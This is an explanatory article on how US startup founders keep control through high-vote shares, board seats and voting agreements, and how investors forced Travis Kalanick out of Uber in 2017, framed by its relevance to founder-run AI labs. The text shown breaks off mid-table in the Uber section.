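# How investors forced out the founders of Uber and WeWork, and what that means for founder-run AI labs

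## How founders keep control of a company, and what investors can do about it

Founder control is a founder's power to decide company matters against the wishes of other shareholders, through votes, board seats or contracts. Many founders of US technology companies keep this power even after selling most of the company to outside investors, but they can still lose it. Investors pushed Travis Kalanick out as chief executive of Uber, the ride-hailing company, in 2017, and Adam Neumann out of WeWork, which rents office space, in 2019, although share structures and board rights seemed to protect both men. These cases matter for AI because founders also run several leading AI developers, including Anthropic and xAI (owned by the rocket company SpaceX). If investors can remove a founder who looks legally secure, they may also have some say over what such a company builds or releases.

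Strong founder control is fairly recent. In the 1980s and 1990s, venture capitalists, who fund young companies in exchange for a stake, often controlled the board after a few rounds of funding. They commonly brought in an experienced manager before the initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. *Do Founders Control Start-up Firms that Go Public* (Broughman and Fried, 2020), a study of 18,000 startups, found that 60% of founders had lost the chief executive's job by the time their companies reached an IPO. A founder raising a first round of venture funding had a 0.4% chance of later controlling a public company for three years. Terms then moved in founders' favor as private money became plentiful. *Ousted* (Aran and Pollman, 2023), a law article on founders who lost the top job despite their control, reports that 3% of IPOs in 2004 involved more than one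 class of voting share. From 2017 to 2019, companies that founders controlled through such classes made up 19% of IPOs.

### Who decides what

Most venture-backed US companies incorporate in Delaware. Under the state's *General Corporation Law*, shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board manages the company or directs those who do. The bylaws or the board determine who becomes chief executive and for how long, though in practice the board usually decides. Holders of a majority of the votes can generally remove a director with or without cause. If directors serve staggered terms, however, shareholders need cause unless the charter (the company's founding document) provides otherwise. If one class of shares elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause.

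Shareholders therefore control the chief executive's job only indirectly, through the directors they elect. According to Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone*, a law firm's note on a 2015 ruling, the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes over the control of US companies, struck down a bylaw that let shareholders dismiss officers themselves. So even a founder with most of the votes can lose the job at a board meeting. Laster (2013), in *Klaassen v. Allegro*, dealt with a dispute between a board and the chief executive it had replaced, who held a majority of the votes. Such a founder has some protection because the directors know that a majority holder can replace them and have a new board give the job back.

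### High-vote shares

A dual-class company has a class of high-vote shares, which carry several votes each, usually 10 or 20. Founders usually hold these shares, so their voting power, or share of all the votes, can exceed their ownership stake.

Suppose a founder owns 20 of a company's 100 shares, and other people own the remaining 80, with one vote each. If each founder share carries 20 votes, the founder has 400 of the 480 votes, or 83%. The results for other numbers of votes per founder share are as follows.

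| Votes per founder share | Founder's votes | Everyone else's votes | Founder's voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 80 | 83% |
| 10 | 200 | 80 | 71% |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 20% |

In general, if the founder owns a fraction *s* of the shares, each founder share carries *k* votes, and every other share carries one:

founder's voting power = *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

A founder who owns a fraction *s* of the shares, each with *k* votes, has a majority once *k* is greater than (1 − *s*)/*s*, assuming all other shares have one vote. For a founder who owns 20%, that threshold is 4, so three votes a share are too few and ten are more than enough. According to Aran and Pollman, WeWork cut the votes on Neumann's shares from 20 each to 10. The same cut would reduce the 20% owner's voting power from 83% to 71%, which is still enough to win any ordinary majority vote.

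By the same formula, a founder keeps a majority of the votes with any stake above 1/(*k* + 1). That is about 9% of the shares if the founder's shares carry ten votes each, and just under 5% if they carry 20. A founder can therefore raise a lot of money without losing control. In the example with ten votes, the company could sell another 119 one-vote shares, more than doubling the total, and the founder would still outvote everyone else by one vote.

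The founder's share of the vote falls when other people hold high-vote shares too. If early investors own another 20 of the ten-vote shares, the founder has 200 of 460 votes, or 43% instead of 71%.

Critics object to the gap between votes and ownership. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, argue that the costs and risks grow as the controller's stake shrinks, because the controller bears less of the loss from a bad decision but keeps the power to make it. Tian and Sonnenfeld (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, argue instead that a founder with most of the votes solves the classic problem of corporate governance, in which hired managers who own no stock face millions of scattered, powerless shareholders. Their argument does not address cases where the founder is the problem. Some companies compromise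 with a sunset provision, a charter clause that converts high-vote shares into ordinary ones after a set period or when the founder leaves, dies or sells.

### Board seats and voting agreements

Shareholder votes matter mainly because they elect directors, and a founder can secure board seats more directly. A Delaware company's charter may give one class of shares the right to elect its own directors. It may also give a particular director more than one vote on the board.

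Investors also usually buy shares with special rights, called preferred stock. These rights can include being repaid before the founders if the company fails or sells for a low price, and preferred holders often elect one or more directors of their own. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees, elects a majority of the directors, so neither founders nor investors control the board.

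A voting agreement is a contract in which shareholders promise to vote for directors chosen by named parties. Investors want one because they often own too few shares to elect directors on their own, as the law firm Gesmer Updegrove explains. A founder with few votes can benefit too. Kalanick held only about 16% of Uber's votes in 2017 but had a contractual right to fill three board seats, according to the *Verified Complaint* (2017) in a lawsuit by Benchmark, one of Uber's large investors.

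How much protection the founder gets depends on the wording. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a US trade body, publishes a model contract, and NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Voting Agreement* (2025) sets out common choices for the drafter:

- A named investor picks a director for as long as it keeps a minimum holding.
- Founders and other large common shareholders pick a director, provided that they still work for the company.
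- One seat goes to whoever is chief executive.
- The other directors agree on an outsider.

Suppose a board has five seats: two for investors, one for the founder's nominee, one for the founder as chief executive, and one for an outsider. If the outsider sides with the investors, they can dismiss the founder as chief executive by three votes to two. Everyone who signed the contract, including the founder, must then vote to replace the old chief executive on the board with the new one. Even 83% of the votes would not let the founder block this, because the founder promised in advance how to cast them. Under the model contract, a founder who no longer works for the company also loses the right to fill the nominee's seat. A founder with more bargaining strength can ask for a seat that depends only on owning shares.

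Founders lean on these board rights mostly while the company is private. After an IPO, high-vote shares do most of the work.

### The informal veto

The charter of a venture-backed company typically gives investors who hold preferred stock a veto over certain acts, such as closing the company, issuing debt, declaring dividends or changing the size of the board. If the company goes ahead without their consent, the act is legally void from the beginning, according to Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet*, a guide to these clauses.

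An informal veto is the power to stop or reverse a founder's choice without a legal right to do so, by threatening something the founder or the company cannot afford. A founder who ignores it breaks no rule, so it works only as far as the threat is frightening. Investors have five main levers:

- They can refuse new money, which hurts most at a company that spends more than it earns.
- They can refuse to buy at the IPO after reading the S-1, the disclosure document a US company files beforehand, and so force it to cut the price or call off the sale.
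- They can sue, for instance by asking the Court of Chancery to cancel a founder's right to name directors.
- They can criticize the founder in public, which hurts the founder's standing with customers, staff and other investors.
- They can leave, by giving up board seats or by selling their shares, for example in a tender offer, an offer to buy shares from existing holders, often employees and early investors.

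Refusing further funding is probably the strongest of these in a private company. Aran and Pollman write that venture capitalists often get more influence from their ability to withhold the next round than from their votes. They fund companies in stages, so they decide whether to invest again every year or two. An existing investor who declines also scares off new ones, who assume the insider knows about a problem. Preferred shareholders get repaid first, so they usually lose less than the founder if the company fails, which makes their threat to withhold money more believable.

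Public criticism is slower. Shareholders at a company with a controlling owner cannot credibly threaten to elect a director. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Fall of the Ivory Tower* (2019) describes their campaigns as long, multi-stage efforts with limited aims. Selling their shares can backfire if the buyer is friendlier to the founder than the seller was.

### Why a founder with the votes may still give way

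A founder who controls the shareholder vote still can't force anyone to invest or lend. When the company is close to running out of cash, whoever offers new funding can set conditions, which may include a new chief executive. The founder can reject the offer and win any shareholder vote on it, but then has to find the money elsewhere.

Personal debt can put just as much pressure on a founder. Founders whose wealth is all in company shares often take a margin loan, which lets them borrow against the shares and keep their votes. Suppose a founder pledges shares worth $500 million for a $100 million loan, and the bank requires collateral worth three times the loan. If the share price falls 40%, the collateral is worth $300 million, the minimum. After any further fall, the bank can demand cash or more shares, or sell the pledged ones. A forced sale may push the price lower, and if the pledged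 shares are high-vote shares that convert to ordinary ones when sold, the founder also loses votes.

The value of a founder's own stake can also be a reason to step down. If investors would pay $10 billion for a company under a new chief executive but only $6 billion under its founder, a founder with 20% of the shares loses $800 million on paper by staying. High-vote shares don't reduce that loss, because they carry extra votes but no extra claim on the company's value. With 5% of the shares, the loss is $200 million, so a founder who controls the company through a very small stake has less to lose by staying.

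Employees can also make a founder's position unworkable. Aran and Pollman point out that employees who lose faith in a founder leak to reporters, walk out or resign in large numbers, and that a company with a bad reputation may have to pay more to hire and keep people. In a business that depends on a few hundred engineers, these problems can do more damage than a lawsuit.

These pressures tend to arrive together, since a scandal can drive away staff, buyers and lenders in the same month. But Aran and Pollman suggest that each founder has a personal tipping point, and that some never reach it. A founder with no personal debts, at a company that earns its own cash, has much less reason to give in.

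### Removal and decision veto

Investors may want to remove a founder and put someone else in charge, or they may want only to veto a particular decision, such as an acquisition or the release of an AI model, and leave the founder in place.

Investors who want to remove a founder can wait until the founder is weak and then make a single demand. To veto a decision, they have to learn of the plan and act before the company carries it out, even if the founder isn't short of money at the time. They are also likely to lack a legal basis for a veto. The acts that usually need preferred holders' consent concern the company's finances and structure, and Aran and Pollman don't include product releases among their examples.

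The threat of removal can work as a veto over decisions, because a founder may drop a plan to keep the job. Removal alone doesn't guarantee that the plan is dropped, because the successor may go ahead with it, and a departed chief executive can keep a board seat and a large block of votes. The public record also overrepresents removals, because a resignation makes the news, while a founder's decision to shelve a project after a call from an investor may leave no trace.

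## Uber, June 2017: five investors ask Travis Kalanick to resign

Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive of Uber on June 20, 2017. He had co-founded the company eight years earlier, and investors valued it at about $68 billion, more than any other venture-backed private company. Five investors sent him a letter that day asking him to resign, and he agreed by about midnight, though neither the directors nor the shareholders had voted him out.

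### What Kalanick controlled

Until then, many people who followed Uber thought that nobody could make him leave. Fortune's *Don't overstate investor power at Uber* (2014) reported that the board could neither overrule nor fire him. According to a March 2017 Financial Times report, cited in the blog post *Reminder* (2017), Kalanick held a majority of the shareholder votes together with Garrett Camp, Uber's other founder, and Ryan Graves, its first employee. Shares from the earliest funding rounds carried ten votes each. After the resignation, some reporters wrote that Kalanick alone still controlled a majority of the voting shares, as in SiliconANGLE's *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick resigns following shareholder revolt* (2017).

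Benchmark, a venture capital firm that had backed Uber since 2011, sued Kalanick in August 2017. Its complaint contains the most detailed figures, which are much lower.

| Approximate share of | Kalanick | Benchmark | All five investors behind the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's stock | 10% | 13% | 28% |
| Uber's votes | 16% | 20% | 40% |
| Class B common stock | 35% | 0.5% | not given |

Kalanick's 10% stake carried 16% of the votes. It would have carried 53% if his shares had ten votes each and everyone else's had one. But Uber's preferred stock also carried extra votes, according to Gizmodo's *Ongoing Uber Power Struggle Is… Still Ongoing*, so Benchmark and other early investors had them too. If all of Kalanick's shares carried ten votes, his 16% implies that more than half of Uber's shares did.

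The claim that the three men together held a majority of all votes is also doubtful. Camp and Graves would have needed more than 34% between them, so on average each would have had more votes than Kalanick. Benchmark also alleged that a charter amendment Kalanick wanted in 2016 would have fallen short of 50% without Benchmark's own 20%, which can't be right if Kalanick and two loyal allies already had a majority. Benchmark was suing him when it gave these numbers, but its case rested on his having too much power, so it had little reason to understate his votes.

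By Benchmark's own account, Kalanick and his allies controlled a majority of the Class B stock, which some reporters probably mistook for a majority of all the votes. Until June 2016 the board had eight voting seats, and the holders of a majority of Class B filled four of them. On May 23, 2016, an Uber officer asked the directors and certain investors to approve three more seats. The amended charter gave the new seats to the Class B majority, and an amended voting agreement committed the large shareholders to vote for whomever Kalanick named. Benchmark signed both documents around June 1. The eleven seats were then allocated as follows.

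| Who filled the seat | Seats | Director in April 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1 | Bill Gurley, a Benchmark partner |
| TPG, a private equity firm | 1 | David Bonderman |
| Expa-1, an investor that had named Camp | 1 | Garrett Camp |
| Whoever was chief executive | 1 | Travis Kalanick |
| Holders of a majority of Class B | 4 | Ryan Graves; Arianna Huffington, a media entrepreneur; Yasir Al Rumayyan of Saudi Arabia's public investment fund; one empty |
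| Kalanick | 3 | all empty |

Al Rumayyan's place in the table is an inference, because every other seat either had a known occupant or belonged to Kalanick and was still empty. The total fits Fortune's *A Challenge to Finding Uber's New COO* (2017), a Reuters report based on Uber's charter, which said high-vote shareholders controlled nine of the eleven seats. The exceptions were Benchmark's seat and TPG's.

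Kalanick had several defenses against dismissal. In April 2017 Uber's board had seven directors, and four of them (Gurley, Bonderman, Huffington and Al Rumayyan) could in theory have outvoted Kalanick, Camp and Graves to dismiss him. But Kalanick could first have filled the three empty seats he controlled, giving him a six-to-four majority. The Class B majority could also have replaced Huffington and Al Rumayyan. According to Axios' *Uber after Travis*, if the board had voted him out, he and his two allies could "effectively dissolve the board."

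Kalanick therefore depended on his rights to name directors and the loyalty of two colleagues, because his 35% of Class B was not a majority without Camp, Graves or some other holder. His most secure protection was the right to fill the three new board seats. If he lost his job as chief executive, he would also lose the seat that came with it, but he could appoint himself to one of the three.

Investors had agreed to all this. Benchmark said it had enough votes to block the 2016 changes, but it approved them. It later said it did so only because Kalanick hid serious misconduct. Kalanick replied that Benchmark already knew of all the allegations involving him, according to Fortune's *Travis Kalanick Calls Uber Investor's Lawsuit Against Him a 'Public and Personal Attack'* (2017). Investors also had a commercial reason to agree, since a firm that insisted on tough terms risked losing the deal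 to a rival.

### The scandals of early 2017

On February 19, 2017, Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published a blog post about sexual harassment by her manager and the indifference of the staff who handled her complaints. Uber hired former US attorney general Eric Holder and his law firm to investigate. The same month, Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sued Uber for theft of trade secrets. Waymo alleged that an engineer, Anthony Levandowski, had downloaded 14,000 confidential files before he left to found a startup, which Uber then bought for an estimated $680 million. A video also came out that showed Kalanick berating an Uber driver who had complained about falling pay. Kalanick apologized and said he needed "leadership help," and the board began to look for a chief operating officer.

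In March the New York Times revealed that Uber had used a software tool called Greyball to deceive officials in places that had banned or resisted its service. Officials who opened the app saw fake cars, or none, so they could not catch Uber's drivers. The US Justice Department opened a criminal investigation.

The board stood by Kalanick in public. Huffington told reporters in March that the directors had not discussed asking him to step down, according to BuzzFeed News' *Why Uber's Board Is Standing By Its CEO*. BuzzFeed's reporters thought he would leave only "of his own volition," given who controlled the board. In February, two early investors, Mitch and Freada Kapor, had written in an open letter to the board that they had reached a "dead end" in trying to influence Uber quietly.

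On May 27 a boating accident killed Kalanick's mother and badly injured his father. In early June reporters revealed that Eric Alexander, who ran Uber's business in Asia, had obtained the medical records of a woman whom an Uber driver had raped in India in 2014. The woman then sued Uber and Kalanick. She alleged that Alexander had shown Kalanick the records, and that the two men and another executive had speculated that she had invented the rape to help a rival. Uber fired Alexander and separately dismissed 20 other employees for harassment, discrimination and similar behavior.

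The directors met for more than six hours on June 11, two days after the funeral of Kalanick's mother. According to a Bloomberg reconstruction on TechCentral, they decided that Emil Michael, Uber's head of business and Kalanick's close confidant, had to leave, and that Kalanick would take a smaller role but remain chief executive. On June 13 Uber published Holder's recommendations, the first of which was to "review and reallocate" Kalanick's responsibilities. Kalanick went on indefinite leave, and a committee of 14 executives took over running the company day to day. According to the Taipei Times (2017), he later said in court that the board, including Gurley, had assured him he could come back when he was emotionally ready.

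Kalanick did not stay away for long. At a staff meeting on the Holder findings, Bonderman, who had been clashing with him, made a sexist remark. Kalanick texted, emailed and called to get his allies to push Bonderman off the board, and Bonderman resigned within hours, according to a New York Times reconstruction reprinted by the Deccan Herald. His resignation left Kalanick's critics with one fewer director. By then, the Times reported, Gurley had concluded that Uber's promises of change weren't enough while Kalanick was chief executive.

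### The letter and the day in Chicago

Gurley spent the weekend of June 17 and 18 collecting investors' signatures. He then sent the letter with Matt Cohler and Peter Fenton, two other Benchmark partners who were on better terms with Kalanick. They found him on Tuesday morning at the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Chicago, where he was interviewing candidates for chief operating officer.

The letter had the title "Moving Uber Forward" and came from Benchmark, First Round Capital, Menlo Ventures, Lowercase Capital and Fidelity Investments. Its text became public in January 2019, when a court unsealed it along with other evidence from the Waymo case, and Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019) has it in full. The investors thanked Kalanick for his vision, then listed the Holder report, the India case, the Waymo suit and Greyball. They wrote that the public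 believed Uber "fundamentally lacks ethical and moral values." They made four demands:

1. Kalanick should resign as chief executive, immediately and permanently.
2. He should fill two of his three board seats with independent directors whom all the other directors supported, and could keep the third for himself. Any later appointments to the two seats should meet the same standard.
3. He should support a search for his successor run by the board, with an independent chair and with a senior manager and a representative of Uber's drivers on the committee.
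4. Uber should immediately hire an experienced chief financial officer, at least for the interim. The investors complained that it had gone without one for more than two years.

The investors cited the Waymo case as a reason to change the leadership, but none of their demands concerned a particular product or project. They did not ask Uber to give up self-driving cars, even though a court might have forced it to drop some of the technology. They also did not ask for changes to Kalanick's shares or votes.

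Kalanick resisted at first and phoned Huffington, one of his strongest defenders on the board, who told him the suggestions were worth considering. Bloomberg's sources said he talked with Cohler and Fenton for about an hour, then thought it over for most of the day. The New York Times' sources described an afternoon of haggling behind a locked door. Both accounts could be true of different parts of the day. Meanwhile, Kalanick's supporters in San Francisco lobbied other investors and tried to arrange a compromise. At around 11:30 p.m., he drafted a statement about his resignation.

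### What Benchmark held back

The closest the investors' letter came to a threat was a warning that Uber's business and reputation would keep eroding, harming everyone with a stake in the company, "including you." The pressure came from what Kalanick's visitors told him, which both sides later described in court papers.

Benchmark alleged that Kalanick signed a letter of his own that evening, addressed to Uber, its board and Benchmark. In it he resigned and promised that two of his three seats would go to independent, experienced, unbiased and diverse directors. Each would need the approval of all but one of the sitting directors, a slightly lower bar than the unanimity the investors had asked for. He also promised to vote his shares accordingly and to amend the voting agreement "as soon as possible." According to the complaint, Benchmark relied on these promises in deciding not to sue Kalanick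 for fraud or join other large shareholders in a public effort to remove him.

Kalanick's account of the exchange was harsher. His lawyers said the Benchmark partners handed him a draft resignation letter and told him he had hours to sign it, or Benchmark would start a public campaign against him. In Fortune's *Uber Co-Founder Travis Kalanick Calls Benchmark Lawsuit a 'Fabrication'* (2017), a Bloomberg report on the filing, he says he signed under duress, after making them strike out wording that described the letter as a "contractual undertaking."

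Each side had a legal motive for its version. Benchmark wanted the court to enforce the promises, so it needed to show that it had given something up for them. Kalanick wanted the court to ignore them and, according to Axios' *Travis Kalanick hits back at Benchmark in Uber lawsuit reply*, argued that no other party to the voting agreement had signed the letter and that he had received nothing in return for giving up his sole right to fill the seats. The second argument fits badly with his claim of duress, because if he signed to avoid a public campaign, he did receive something: he was spared the campaign. But both sides agreed on the main point, that Kalanick faced a public fight if he refused.

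Kalanick did not keep his promise to amend the voting agreement. He received a draft on about June 27 and replied by email three days later that he was "not ready to sign."

### Why he signed

The five investors could not have voted Kalanick out with 40% of the votes. Even with a majority, his and his allies' control of the Class B seats would have been an obstacle. A few hours before the resignation, people close to the talks told Axios that litigation was possible. But Axios' *Group of Uber investors wants a new CEO* reported that the investors did not really have the legal ability to fire Kalanick as long as Camp and Graves remained loyal.

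Fortune (2017) reported that Uber had "billions in the bank," so a refusal to fund the next round would have taken time to hurt the company. The investors' threat could do damage much sooner. Uber had no chief operating officer, chief financial officer or general counsel, and Kalanick was in Chicago that day to fill one of these posts. Few good candidates would join a company whose largest investors were publicly trying to remove its chief executive. Axios suggested that Kalanick may have realized how hard recruiting and fundraising would become after a public vote of no confidence.

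The fraud suit threatened the three extra board seats that made Kalanick hardest to remove. Benchmark said those seats had required its consent, so a court could cancel them if it found he had obtained that consent by fraud. The suit would also have aired the Waymo and India allegations for months.

Kalanick also could not be sure of his allies. On the day he resigned, Camp published a blog post saying that Uber had "neglected parts of our culture" in the rush to grow (Reuters in Fortune, *Uber Co-Founder Travis Kalanick Resigns as CEO Under Investor Pressure*, 2017). The next day Camp wrote on Twitter that change was "healthy, and needed." Michael had left, and Huffington had advised Kalanick to consider the demands. No public document shows that Camp or Graves had agreed to vote against him, and Axios could not establish whether either had switched sides. But Kalanick needed at least some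 of their Class B votes to keep his majority in that class, and he had only hours to find out whether he still had them.

The deadline probably helped the investors a good deal. Most of Uber's other shareholders learned of the letter only from reporters or the published story, and some of them turned out to support Kalanick, or at least to oppose Benchmark's methods. In August one group wrote to Benchmark to complain that it had demanded the resignation "on a few hours' notice" and held Uber hostage to a public relations disaster, tactics the group called "ethically dubious," according to Fortune (2017). With a week to organize, Kalanick might have put together a bloc as large as the investors' 40%.

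Kalanick also had a financial reason to settle. His 10% stake was worth about $6.8 billion on paper at the last valuation, and as far as Axios knew he had never sold a share. Each 10% fall in Uber's value would have cost him about $680 million. BuzzFeed's reporters had pointed to a similar case at Zenefits, a human resources startup, in 2016. Its founder, Parker Conrad, controlled three of the four board seats, so he could hardly be fired. David Sacks, the second in command, had to persuade him that the company, and so his own large stake, would do better without him. Conrad left with a severance payment and reportedly regretted leaving.

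Kalanick also gave up less by resigning than it first appeared. He kept his shares, his votes and, under the investors' terms, a seat on the board. A founder in that position can hope to return, and Benchmark later accused him of planning to.

Axios pointed out that the five firms had also endangered their own reputations with other founders, who might now choose different backers. They are unlikely to have taken that risk over bad publicity alone, and Geoff Smith, a journalist at Fortune, suspected another motive. According to *Travis Kalanick 2.0 Launches Today* (McGirt, 2017), he pointed out that the investors had known Kalanick's management style from the start, and wondered whether Uber's business was failing to live up to its hype. In their letter, the investors complained at length about the lack of a finance chief, which lends his suspicion some support. But Uber was still growing,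 and Smith offered no evidence that the investors had lost faith in the business.

Kalanick has explained his resignation in different ways. In his statement that night, he said he was stepping aside "at this difficult moment in my personal life" so that Uber could go back to building "rather than be distracted with another fight." Two months later, his lawyers said he had relented "given his emotional state" and accused Benchmark of striking "at the most shameful of times," just after his mother's death. The lawyers needed to show duress, but his own statement suggests that grief did play a part. By 2026, in a video released by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in his new robotics company, he blamed his removal on "extreme wokeness" and stood by every decision he had made at Uber, according to *Travis Kalanick is back* (Roberts, 2026).

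Grief probably made Kalanick more willing to give in, and the loss of allies made the outcome of a fight hard to predict. But the threat of a public fight would have been serious for any founder in his position. He could legally have resisted, but that would have damaged the company that held nearly all his wealth.

### Two days later

On June 21 Gurley left the board and Cohler, one of the two men who had carried the letter to Chicago, took over Benchmark's seat. TPG replaced Bonderman with another partner, David Trujillo. On about June 22 Kalanick gave up the seat reserved for the chief executive, as required, and appointed himself to one of the three seats created in 2016. Benchmark later asked a court to cancel that appointment, although the investors had said in their letter that he could keep one seat for himself. As a director, he could vote on his successor.

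## Uber, August 2017 to January 2018: the lawsuit and the SoftBank deal

Kalanick still had a good deal of power at Uber seven weeks after he resigned. He was a director, he could fill two empty board seats when he chose, and his shares still carried ten votes each. Benchmark sued to take the seats away from him, but no court ever ruled on its main accusation, fraud. His power shrank only in January 2018, when investors led by SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate that also financed WeWork, bought 17.5% of Uber and new rules on voting and board seats took effect.

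### What Benchmark asked the court to do

Benchmark sued Kalanick in the Court of Chancery on August 10, 2017. Axios' *Scoop* pointed out that venture capital firms don't usually sue a fellow director of their most valuable investment. In its complaint, Benchmark accused Kalanick of packing the board to protect himself from scrutiny and prepare his return as chief executive. It also blamed him for the slow search for a successor, citing a New York Times report that several candidates had dropped out because of his involvement.

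Benchmark made four claims in the suit, relying partly on section 225 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets the court decide whether a director validly holds a seat and whether a shareholder vote was valid.

| Claim | Benchmark's argument | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid shareholder vote (section 225) | Kalanick hid important facts from shareholders when Uber asked them in 2016 to approve three more board seats | Cancel the three seats |
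| Invalid appointment (section 225) | Kalanick had put himself in one of those seats after he resigned | Remove him from the board |
| Fraud | He hid the facts on purpose to get Benchmark's signature | Void the 2016 clauses, bar him from board business and award damages |
| Broken promises, if the other claims failed | In his letter of June 20 he had agreed to let other directors approve two of his nominees | Make him sign a voting agreement that said so |

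Benchmark also accused him of breaching his fiduciary duty, the legal duty of directors and executives to act in the shareholders' interest. It argued that because he stood to gain personally from the three seats, he had to tell shareholders everything important before they voted.

To prove fraud, Benchmark needed to show that Kalanick knew something it didn't when it signed, around June 1, 2016. Its best evidence concerned Levandowski, the engineer in the Waymo case. Uber had hired Stroz Friedberg, a forensic firm, to find out whether he had taken files from Google, and Stroz had interim findings by April 2016. Uber had also admitted in the Waymo case that Levandowski told Kalanick in March 2016 that he had five discs of Google information. Benchmark said nobody had told it about the interim findings or the discs. Stroz's final report was less useful to Benchmark because it came out two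 months after the vote.

Benchmark's claim that it would have refused consent is harder to assess. Kalanick got the three seats as part of a $3.5 billion investment by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Uber Ends Board Spat, Sets Up Softbank Deal* (2017). Benchmark may therefore have accepted the seats partly to get the Saudi money, and might have done so even if it had known more.

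Benchmark asked for a temporary order to stop Kalanick from filling the two empty board seats while the case ran. The order would also let the board act only with a majority that did not count his vote.

Even if Benchmark had won its lawsuit completely, Kalanick would have kept some of his power. Uber's board would have gone back to eight seats, four of them still controlled by the Class B majority that he and his allies had held in 2016. He would also have kept his ten-vote shares, which Benchmark had not challenged.

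### Kalanick's reply and the rival letter

Kalanick's lawyers called the fraud claim "a fabrication articulated for the first time in its complaint," according to Fortune. They said the temporary order would "silence and sideline" him, essentially what Benchmark hoped to win at the end of the case. They also pointed out that his work had turned Benchmark's $12 million investment into more than $7 billion.

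The most effective argument from Kalanick's lawyers was that the voting agreement sent disputes to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. They added that Benchmark had threatened an arbitration demand before choosing to go to court. Insurance Journal's *Uber CEO Claims Venture Capital Lawsuit Against Him Should Go to Arbitration* (2017) noted that arbitration would probably keep the details of the claims out of public view. Privacy mattered because the threat of a public fight had helped to make Kalanick resign in June.

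On August 11, three shareholders who sided with Kalanick wrote to Benchmark and the board. They were Shervin Pishevar, an early investor and a friend of Kalanick; Ron Burkle of Yucaipa; and Adam Leber of Maverick. They asked Benchmark to give up its board seat and sell at least 75% of its shares, and said they had buyers ready. They also asked the directors to hold a symbolic vote on the lawsuit that day. *Read the Letter Uber Shareholders Sent Benchmark* (Nusca, 2017) includes the full text.

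The three argued that the suit would damage Uber's goodwill and make it harder to raise money and hire a chief executive. They were wrong to write that Benchmark had sued the company. Uber was a defendant only so that a ruling would bind it, and Benchmark sought no damages from it. The three said many other shareholders agreed with them but named none.

Benchmark kept its board seat. Pishevar's group could embarrass the firm but had nothing that Benchmark needed. According to BuzzFeed News' *Former Uber CEO's Latest Legal Victory*, Pishevar later tried to join the lawsuit after getting no answer to his approaches.

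### A ruling on procedure, and a new chief executive

On August 30, Court of Chancery judge Samuel Glasscock paused the case and sent it to arbitration. He said the arbitration agreement left him no choice (Montgomery, 2017, *Uber Investor Suit To Oust Kalanick Halted For Arbitration*). Kalanick had asked him to dismiss the suit instead. A single arbitrator would now decide whether Kalanick stayed on the board (Bloomberg Law, 2017, *Uber’s Kalanick Prevails in Having Benchmark Suit Arbitrated*). The arbitrator could also send the case back to court (Korosec, 2017, *Lawsuit Against Ex-Uber CEO Travis Kalanick Heads to Arbitration*).

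Glasscock also declined to issue the temporary order, although an arbitrator could still do so. For the time being, Kalanick could vote as a director and fill his two empty seats.

That same morning he had received a standing ovation when he appeared on stage at a staff meeting to help introduce his successor. The board had voted unanimously three days earlier to offer the job to Dara Khosrowshahi, the head of the travel company Expedia, iNFOnews' *Investor suit against former Uber CEO moved to arbitration* reported. Kalanick voted for him, according to BuzzFeed News' *Uber Searches For Harmony*.

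### Kalanick appoints two directors

Khosrowshahi soon proposed to limit Kalanick's power. On Thursday, September 28, he and Goldman Sachs, an investment bank that owned Uber shares, put a plan to the board as part of an effort to sell billions of dollars of stock to SoftBank. Benner and Issac, in *Inside the new proposal that exacerbated Uber's board divisions*, a New York Times report, described its main terms:

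- Every share would carry one vote.
- A former Uber officer could return as chief executive only with the approval of two-thirds of the directors and two-thirds of the shareholders.
- Kalanick could keep his own seat if Khosrowshahi agreed, but one of his two empty seats would go to SoftBank. The other would go to the head of a very large company, whom the board and the shareholders would have to approve.
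- Khosrowshahi could nominate successors to three other directors if they left.
- Uber would hold its IPO by 2019.

Parts of the plan would have protected Khosrowshahi as well as the shareholders. Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert at the University of Delaware, told the Times that public shareholders generally oppose some of its terms, and that such terms "typically show up when you have poor management."

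Kalanick responded the next day by giving his two empty board seats to Ursula Burns, a former head of Xerox, and John Thain, a former head of Merrill Lynch. He did not tell the company or the other directors beforehand. He said he was acting "in light of a recent board proposal to dramatically restructure the board," according to Lincoln Daily News' *Uber's Kalanick reignites power struggle* (2017). In a letter to staff, Khosrowshahi called the move "disappointing" and "highly unusual."

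Benchmark had wanted the court to prevent exactly this. Burns and Thain had the experience that Kalanick had promised in June, but he had not asked any other director to approve them. The directors disagreed about whether he had the right to name anyone. Even so, most were reluctant to oppose the appointments, according to the Times. The board seated both directors in time for its meeting on October 3, Fortune (2017) reported.

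### The October compromise

At that meeting the directors, including Kalanick and his two nominees, voted unanimously for a milder version of the plan. They kept the one-vote-per-share rule and the 2019 IPO target. They also agreed to enlarge the board from 11 seats to 17 and require two-thirds of the board to approve any new chief executive.

Kalanick's opponents dropped several demands, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). He did not have to give SoftBank a board seat, Khosrowshahi did not get the power to nominate three directors, and a former officer would not need a two-thirds shareholder vote to return as chief executive. Axios' *Uber board splits difference with Travis Kalanick* (2017) reported two limits on Kalanick. He could not chair a board committee, and if he became chief executive again, Benchmark would be free to sell all its shares. Both rules also applied to other current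 and former officers, including Khosrowshahi.

With one vote a share, voting power would match ownership. By Benchmark's figures, Kalanick would fall from about 16% of the votes to 10%, and Benchmark from 20% to 13%. The five investors who had asked him to resign would fall from 40% to 28%. All of them would lose roughly a third of their voting power, so the rule would not change Kalanick's power relative to Benchmark's much.

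The new allocation of board seats hurt Kalanick far more. Uber (2019) set out the final arrangement in its IPO prospectus.

| Who filled the seat | From June 2016 | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of a majority of Class B | 4 | 0 |
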